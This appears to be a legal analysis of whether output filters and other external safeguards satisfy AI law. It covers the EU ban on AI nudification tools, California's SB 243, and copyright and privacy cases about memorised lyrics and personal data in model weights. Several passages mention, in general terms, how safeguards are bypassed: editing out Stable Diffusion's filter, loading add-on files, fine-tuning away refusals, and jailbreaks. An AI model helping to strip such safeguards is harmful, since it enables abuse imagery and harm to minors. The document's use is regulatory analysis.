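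According to the recitals, the ban excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if their intimate parts aren't exposed and they aren't engaged in sexually explicit activity. It therefore wouldn't cover many of Grok's bikini edits of adults on X. The definition for children, which comes from a 2011 directive, also centres on sexual conduct and sexual organs. X's block on revealing clothing is stricter than the new law in this respect. Victims of bikini edits still have to rely on the Digital Services Act, privacy law or national criminal law.

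This rule places little responsibility on users. A business or school breaks the ban only if it uses an AI system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, and the AI Act doesn't treat people using a system privately as "deployers". Criminal law may still apply to the boy, but if Studybell's safeguards are poor, the AI Act holds Studybell responsible, not the school that bought the editor for history lessons.

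The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure applies to most companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. If Studybell had a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine would be €350,000. People can also complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court.

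Who enforces the ban depends on the product. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both, and the Commission also has powers over AI embedded in the largest platforms. Together, these powers should cover Grok both on X and in its separate app. National authorities supervise most other companies. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

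### Could filters alone pass?

The regulation requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, taking foreseeable misuse into account. The safeguards must also correct misuse the provider observes or hears about. Recital 12 gives examples of suitable measures, sorted here by whether they change the main model's weights.

| Measure in the recital | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|
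| Data cleaning | Yes, if the provider trains on the cleaned data |
| Refusal training | Yes |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | Usually no |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | No |
| Content classification and filtering | No |
| Usage restrictions | No |
| Abuse detection | No |
| Notice and action (handling reports from users and victims) | No |

The recital lists measures that safeguards "could include", so a provider need not use them all, and it doesn't rank retraining above filtering. It also says that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. This is the best argument for external safeguards, because it means providers can comply by preventing forbidden images without removing the capability from the model.

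However, a classifier alone would probably fail the test, which includes a duty to correct misuse. Someone also has to receive complaints, find out how users got round the classifier and repair it. The recital suggests that the provider of a hosted product might track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. Studybell would need at least a form that a girl or her parents could use to report a picture, and staff who act on the report the same day.

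The recital also explains that a filter is "adequate" only if it meets two conditions. It must be in line with the state of the art, and it must demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider could meet the first condition and still fail the second, much as a company can follow industry custom and still be found negligent.

Competitors' products are the easiest evidence of the state of the art. Reuters gave the same or similar requests to chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and all of them refused. A company whose editor complies with requests that three rivals refused will find it hard to call its safeguards state of the art. If the rivals combine refusal training with filters, a regulator may also ask why the company used only filters. But the regulator should judge the product by how well it performs. A hosted editor with a very good filter could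 reasonably pass without refusal training, while an editor that fails a fifth of the time should not pass even if it uses both.

A company needs test results to show that its filters "demonstrably" work, but testing for child abuse images is legally risky because producing one is normally a crime. The regulation allows for red-teaming and evaluation, but only where national law provides a defence. Studybell could avoid most of this legal risk by testing with photos of adult volunteers. If 3,000 staged requests produced no nude image, the failure rate for requests like those would probably be below 0.1%. Studybell would still need to check that the filter works on pictures of teenagers, for instance by confirming that it recognises ordinary, clothed photos of them as photos of real people.

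Which measures are reasonable depends on the product. A school editor doesn't need to produce nudity, so Studybell can block all of it at a very low threshold, or stop pupils from uploading photographs of people. A general art tool has to allow nude figures that show no identifiable person, and the regulation expressly allows medical images and clothing try-on apps under certain conditions. The art tool's filter therefore has to determine whether a picture shows a real person and whether that person consented, which is much harder than detecting skin.

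Filters alone look inadequate for a model with downloadable weights. The safeguards have to withstand foreseeable circumvention that needs no "significant technical modification", and people could turn off the safety filter in Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, by changing a line of code. A provider planning to release weights would need to build the protection into the model, most durably by keeping sexual images out of the training data. The recital softens the duty to correct later misuse by taking the method of release into account, since nobody can recall every copy, but it doesn't say that an open model may initially be released with weaker protection.

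The article says "reliably prevent", but its recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles. A provider whose filter cut forbidden edits by 90% might satisfy a generous reading of the recital. If the remaining 10% came to thousands of pictures a week, a court could still hold that the filter didn't reliably prevent them.

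### What the draft guidelines can and can't settle

The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect, and they are open for comment until 8 January 2027. They are meant to explain how the two new points apply and will supplement the Commission's existing guidelines on Article 5.

Providers that rely on external safeguards most need the final version to specify how much evidence is enough. It could give example tests, with a number of requests and a failure rate for each kind of product. It could also specify whether loading a small add-on file trained by someone else counts as a significant technical modification. Loading such a file is a common way to remove an open image model's restraints. If this doesn't count as a significant modification, refusal training in an open model may fail the test almost as easily as a detachable filter.

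Even clear guidelines won't bind the courts. The European Commission describes its existing guidelines on Article 5 as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. A company that follows the final guidelines will have good evidence that it acted reasonably, and the Commission would look inconsistent if it fined that company. But a victim who sued could still persuade a judge that the guidelines required too little.

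### Two other standards: the EU code of practice and California's SB 243

The AI Act addresses large-scale dangers, such as help with making weapons, through separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. These providers can use the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, mitigations must be appropriate and sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and providers must account for how they release the model. The measures it lists as possible include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages.

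Test results from ordinary traffic therefore aren't enough. If customers can download or fine-tune the model, the provider also has to consider how it could behave after someone trains away its refusals. For a hosted model that outsiders can't fine-tune, strong classifiers with account checks and monitoring could still be enough.

Signing the code is voluntary and gives limited protection. According to the recitals of the European Union's 2026 regulation, codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the act. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, months before the image edits. The chapter concentrates on four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation), so signing it did not show that xAI had prepared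 for sexual deepfakes.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

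| | EU ban on sexual deepfake systems | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the safeguard must do | Reliably prevent the material and correct misuse | Reduce the danger and hold up under attack | Follow a protocol for preventing self-harm content, with crisis referrals |
| Could external safeguards be enough? | Yes for a hosted product; doubtful for open weights | Sometimes for a hosted model; hardly for open weights | Yes |
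| Who can act on a failure | Regulators, and individuals in court | The Commission, under the AI Act itself | Anyone whom a violation injures |

Studybell's classifier of 20 March, with its crisis line number, is close to what SB 243 describes. The company would first argue that the law doesn't apply, because it excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as productivity. The parents could answer that a chatbot that responds warmly when a fifteen-year-old confides in it can meet social needs, whatever its maker calls it.

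If SB 243 applies, the parents could seek an injunction and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. Studybell's compliance with it wouldn't end their other claims, because its duties add to those under existing law. For example, Studybell might have published a sensible protocol but tested it carelessly.

SB 243 sets no maximum failure rate. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but that number does not measure how often a referral was needed. The referrals that OpenAI cites in the Raine case would have raised the reported total, although they did not prevent Adam's death.

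### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

Critics of open-ended standards fairly complain that an engineer can't program "adequate" into a filter, and that a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover wants to know before launch whether a 0.1% failure rate is acceptable. Large firms can hire lawyers and testers to reduce the uncertainty. Small ones may block far more than the law requires or leave the market. Even supporters of the ban saw a danger in careless wording. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the proposal as protection for victims but wanted lawmakers to ensure it spared legitimate uses.

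Precise technical rules would be easier to follow, but like an over-specific court order, they can go out of date. Platforms have long looked for abuse images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known ones. A law requiring only this method would have missed most of what Grok produced, because each edit was a new picture with no fingerprint on file. A rule requiring Anthropic's 2025 classifier design would have been outdated within a year. Attackers can also learn from a fixed rule exactly which safeguards they have to get past.

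Like Meta's two-hour limit, SB 243's three-hour reminder is easy to check but may protect nobody. It would not have helped the girl at Studybell, who got a harmful reply to a single message.

European law allows rules that carry penalties to be fairly vague. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a criminal case against a supermarket manager, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a loosely worded definition of medicines because people in business can be expected to take legal advice. By that standard, "reasonable and adequate" is probably clear enough, particularly with a recital that lists measures and explains what they must achieve.

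The timing is harder to defend, because although companies had the final text from July 2026, the ban began to apply more than a month before the consultation on the guidelines ended. The authorities could reduce the unfairness by acting first on obvious cases, such as apps sold for undressing people and general editors that do it when plainly asked. A provider whose filter fails only against an unusual attack, and who fixes it within days, has a much stronger case for not being fined until the guidelines are final.

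## Copyright, personal data and deletion orders: when the model itself is the problem

Safety law mostly judges a chatbot by what it does to people, but copyright and privacy law also restrict what a company may copy or keep, even if nobody outside the company ever sees it. Suppose Studybell had trained its model on a songwriter's lyrics and on private messages between pupils and school counsellors, then added a filter to stop the chatbot from repeating either. The songwriter could argue that the model's weights still contain an unlicensed copy of the lyrics, and the pupils could argue that Studybell still holds their private information.

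A filter can fix the problem if the law prohibits the output, but not if it prohibits what the model's weights contain. Judges and regulators have had to decide which applies in disputes, some of them about filters already in use. None of these disputes concerned a physical injury, but they are the closest precedents on whether blocking outputs is enough.

### How a song gets into the weights

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. If a text appears many times in the training data, as popular lyrics do, the model can learn to predict it almost perfectly, which researchers call memorisation. If the model gives each correct next token in a 100-token song a 99% chance, it will reproduce the whole song in about 37% of attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it gives each correct token a 20% chance, as it might for a song it has never seen, the chance is about one in 10⁷⁰.

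Because the weights don't store the lyrics as readable text, lawyers can argue about whether the model contains a copy or merely tends to produce one.

### Concord v. Anthropic: guardrails under a court order

In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, listing 500 songs in their complaint. They asked the court to order the company, until trial, to keep its existing filters against reproducing lyrics and to stop training new models on unauthorised copies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024) reports that Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended an agreement about the filters at a hearing. The parties reached one, and she approved it in January 2025.

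The agreement, set out in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), requires Anthropic to keep its "guardrails" and apply them consistently to the inputs and outputs of new models and products. Anthropic may change the guardrails if they don't become materially less effective. If lyrics get through, the publishers can notify the company in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and explain when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the judge to enforce the agreement.

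This is a good model for a quick interim remedy in a safety case. It covers future products, leaves the engineering to the company and gives the other side a way to report failures. But it sets no maximum failure rate and specifies no test. If Anthropic's filters had let through one request in twenty, the company could have met the basic duty by keeping that rate the same. The publishers would also need measurements from before and after a change to prove that the filters had become worse.

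The agreement contains no admission of wrongdoing and left open whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics. In March 2025, Lee refused to order a halt to that training because the publishers had not shown that it would do them irreparable harm. The same month, she dismissed their claims over infringement by Claude's users but let them revise those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers’ AI Copyright Suit* (2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc v Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the court allowed a revised claim that Anthropic profits from users' infringement, since it allegedly earns money each time a customer requests lyrics and each time Claude supplies them. The agreement to keep a filter therefore settled one request for an interim order, but the main lawsuit continued.

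### Bartz v. Anthropic: copies inside, none outside

Output filtering mattered more in a case that three authors brought against Anthropic over their books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, had bought and scanned millions of others, and had used parts of this library to train Claude. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup had to decide whether American copyright law allowed this as "fair use", which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

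The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) assumes, as the plaintiffs contended, that each trained model had memorised their books almost word for word. Judge Alsup noted that software around the model filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs so that no infringing text reached users. He compared this to the limits that stopped people from using Google's book search to read whole books. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Alsup wrote that if it had, they "would have a different case". He held that training the models was fair use, and that this covered any copies inside them.

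Alsup's reasoning is the best judicial support for the view that an external safeguard can make a model's troublesome contents tolerable. However, he found the training lawful largely because Anthropic had used the books to create something very different from them, and he did not say that a filter would excuse copying regardless of its purpose. As Wiggin and Dana's *Bartz v Anthropic* points out, the plaintiffs didn't challenge the text that the model produced before filtering, so the order doesn't address it. If the filter later failed, they could bring a new case over the outputs.

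Anthropic's filter gave it no defense over the pirated library, because the company had no right to build a permanent collection from stolen copies, whatever Claude later showed its users. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement required the company to destroy the pirated files but not the models it had trained.

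A company can also keep copied text out of its outputs without a filter. Two days after Alsup's order, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Testers who tried hard to make Meta's Llama models recite the plaintiffs' books had got no more than 50 words from any book. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the judge did not consider whether the weights were copies and discussed memorisation only as a possible source of harm to the market for the books.

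### Getty Images v. Stability AI: why the claim about outputs disappeared

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the British company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, claiming among other things that the model could generate images that infringed Getty's copyright. Getty dropped this claim shortly before closing arguments in June 2025. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the judge, Smith (2025), explained that Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim.

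The court never decided whether blocking prompts cures infringement, though a provider might cite Getty's dropped claim as proof that it does. In December 2025, Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, quoted a letter in which Getty said its decision to drop the claim reflected "the impact of oral evidence". She insisted that the court's order record that Getty had fought the claim until closing arguments and then abandoned it, so that nobody could later say she had ruled on it. She also did not have to decide whether reworded prompts would still produce copies, or what effect the block could have on downloaded versions of the model.

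Getty also argued that the weights were an "infringing copy", which British law forbids companies to import or distribute. It accepted that the model did not store its photographs, but argued that making the weights had involved copying them, which would have been illegal if it had happened in Britain. Smith rejected this in November 2025, ruling that something that has never contained a copy of a work can't be an infringing copy.

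The judge also decided what would follow if a higher court disagreed and held that the weights were an infringing copy. People in Britain had downloaded Stable Diffusion, perhaps millions of times, and each download would count as an import. Using Stability's hosted service would not, because the weights stayed on servers abroad. A provider that doesn't release its weights may therefore avoid a claim it would face if it offered the same model for download.

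Smith did find that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks in a limited number of cases, because some versions of the model added Getty's watermarks to generated pictures. Stability was therefore liable for certain outputs even though its weights were lawful. Smith refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark finding, but let Getty appeal the ruling on the weights. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026), the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026. It does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

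### GEMA v. OpenAI: lyrics in the weights

A week after Smith's first judgment, a court in Munich reached the opposite result about a different model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that OpenAI had copied the lyrics both by memorising them in the model and by showing them to users (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It also held that the legal exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works to analyse them, did not cover the training itself.

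GEMA showed that very simple prompts, such as asking for a song's chorus, produced the lyrics. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* reports that the court thought the texts too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify which data in the model made up each song. The court disagreed, since a work can be fixed in the weights even if nobody can locate it.

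GEMA won an injunction, information about the infringement, and damages. The injunction covers reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which names GPT-4 and GPT-4o as the models at issue. The court rejected only a claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them (PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025)).

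A perfect output filter would satisfy the injunction's ban on showing users the lyrics. To address the copies in the weights, OpenAI would need a licence, a model that no longer contained the songs, or perhaps servers outside Germany. Osborne Clarke observes that rights holders may now be able to challenge the memorisation as well as the output. OpenAI has appealed to Munich's higher regional court, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

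The English and German rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stored none of its photographs, while GEMA proved that it could retrieve whole lyrics. Smith's reasoning allows a future claimant to show that a model contains a copy, but the claimant would still have to persuade an English court to accept the Munich court's view that retrieving a text proves the model contains it.

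To check whether a company has complied with an order about the weights, a tester needs access to the model with its filters off. ChatGPT may refuse to recite a song only because a filter recognised the title. If the company used unlearning, the tester should also check whether a little further training makes the model produce the lyrics again.

The EU's highest court may not settle the question soon. In its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over news articles that the Gemini chatbot allegedly used for training and in its answers. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, gave a non-binding opinion in November 2026. He recommended rejecting the questions about training as inadmissible because nothing showed that Gemini had trained on the articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de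 Justicia*, 2026). He nevertheless said that training involves copying (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

Szpunar also thought Gemini may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it looks up articles and reuses them in its answers. An external fix suits that problem well because the articles come from a live search, and Google could stop retrieving them without changing the model's weights.

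### False statements about real people

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate. The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this rule to challenge fixes that only hide a false statement. Its first complaint about ChatGPT, filed with Austria's regulator in April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had given for an unnamed public figure. That figure was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, according to Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024). According to noyb's *AI hallucinations*, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block the data on certain prompts, which would leave the false information in the system.

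The second complaint came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison (Fortune (2025)). With noyb's help, he complained to Norway's regulator in March 2025. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb wants OpenAI to delete the defamatory information and fine-tune the model to prevent similar errors.

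ChatGPT had already stopped producing the story. According to noyb, an update had enabled it to search the web when asked about a person, but the false information might still be inside the model. The group argues that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to what it publishes.

The argument is strongest when false data can come out again, for example in a version without web search. But the weights probably do not contain the murder story the way they can contain a song. More likely, ChatGPT invented it by combining a real name with patterns from crime reports, and might have invented something else if asked again. If so, there is no false record to delete, and noyb's request for fine-tuning makes more sense than its request for deletion.

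Blocking a name also suppresses accurate information. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever its output would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue because ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had been in prison. Such a block stops the false claim, but it also stops true statements about the mayor and about anyone else called Brian Hood.

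Italy's regulator accepted something close to this compromise in 2023. It told OpenAI to let people have false statements about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it couldn't correct such statements and offered to erase them. Neither of noyb's complaints appears to have produced a published ruling on whether blocking is enough.

### When does a model contain personal data?

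In *Opinion 28/2024*, published in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, gave general answers to questions from Ireland's regulator, including when a model counts as anonymous and what happens if a company trained a model on data it had no right to use. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself.

According to *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining them through its ordinary outputs are both "insignificant". Regulators must consider every method that the company or someone else is reasonably likely to use. A good filter helps with ordinary outputs, but it doesn't stop someone from extracting the data by running the weights without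 the filter.

Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that language models store no personal data. On that view, a company has to deal with a person's data in the chatbot's outputs but not in its weights. The EDPB's case-by-case test is better, because only some models can recite private details.

If a company broke the law when training a model, regulators can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to retrain the model or erase some or all of the dataset (CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*). The opinion also mentions erasing the model itself, if proportionate. But if the company has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not necessarily make later use of the model unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*.

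The EDPB lists filters among the measures that can help a company show that its interest in using personal data outweighs the harm to the people concerned. A filter would therefore help Studybell show that it had reduced the danger to pupils whose counselling messages were in its training data, but not that it had been entitled to train on those messages.

### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further in several settlements, requiring companies to destroy models they built with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because it takes away what the company gained by breaking the law. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* recounts that the FTC made a similar demand of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019.

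| Company and year of settlement | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept pictures from accounts they had deactivated | Models and algorithms built with users' photos and videos |
| WW and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent | The data, and models or algorithms built with them |
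| Edmodo, 2023 | A school platform collected children's data without valid consent from parents or schools | Models or algorithms built with those data |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Unreliable face recognition led staff to accuse innocent shoppers of theft | Customers' images, and algorithms built with them |

The companies agreed to these terms, so no court tested them in a full trial. Mintz (2024) reports that Everalbum had 90 days to delete its models and that the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed in January 2022 that it had deleted them.

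These cases, apart from Rite Aid, were mainly about how the companies had obtained or kept the data. A filter can't fix that, because even if a model never repeats a child's details, the company still benefits from what the model learned from them. Rite Aid is closer to a safety case. The FTC objected that the pharmacy chain had not taken reasonable steps to prevent its system from harming shoppers, and the settlement also barred it from using face recognition for security for five years. That ban protected shoppers directly, and the deletion stopped the company from reusing the face images it had collected.

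The FTC now seems less keen on this remedy. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador said people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures". He said all options remained available, but a remedy has to solve the actual problem. The same day, the FTC announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

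Deletion is easier to justify for a small face-recognition system than for a general chatbot. Suppose pupils' private messages supplied one million of the ten trillion words in a model's training data. Deleting the model would discard everything it learned from the other words because of one ten-millionth of the total. But if companies could always keep the model, they might take the data first and treat any later fine as a fee. Requiring the company to exclude the messages from its next model, and to pay more than it gained from them, would often be a fairer penalty.

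### Is a dangerous capability like a memorised song?

A claimant in a safety case might use the same reasoning as GEMA. If an unfiltered model gives instructions for making a nerve agent in response to simple prompts, the instructions are in its weights, just as the lyrics were. The filter only hides them, and anyone who steals the weights can remove the filter. The claimant could therefore argue that a court should treat the capability as the defect and order the company to remove it before a disaster happens.

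The main obstacle is that a company can infringe people's copyright or privacy rights by copying or using their material, even if no one is injured, whereas negligence and product liability normally require an injury. A person usually can't claim damages just because a model could have helped someone attack them. A court may consider the hidden capability when deciding whether a design was too dangerous, but that doesn't make the capability itself illegal.

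A capability is also harder to define than a song. GEMA's case involved nine sets of lyrics, which a tester could look for one by one. Because a model can work out a dangerous recipe from ordinary chemistry, an order to remove "knowledge of nerve agents" might be too vague to enforce, or might stop the model from helping doctors treat poisoning.

Lawmakers can ban certain models if they define them narrowly. A British bill introduced in 2025 proposed making it a crime to possess an AI image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. It did not cover every model that could be misused that way. The EU's ban on undressing tools likewise excludes general image models with reliable safeguards.

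The EDPB's test is more useful in a safety case than the idea that a dangerous capability is itself an infringement. Under that test, a court could ask how likely anyone is to extract the dangerous material by any method people are reasonably likely to try. For a hosted model, the main routes are jailbreaks, errors in the surrounding software and theft of the weights. Good filters and security might make all three unlikely. For a model with public weights, only a change made before release could reduce the danger much.

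The girl's parents would therefore be unlikely to win an order deleting Studybell's model merely because it can still write self-harm advice that a working filter blocks. They would have a better chance if Studybell had trained the model on their daughter's private messages without permission. They could then object to the model even if it never gave another harmful reply.
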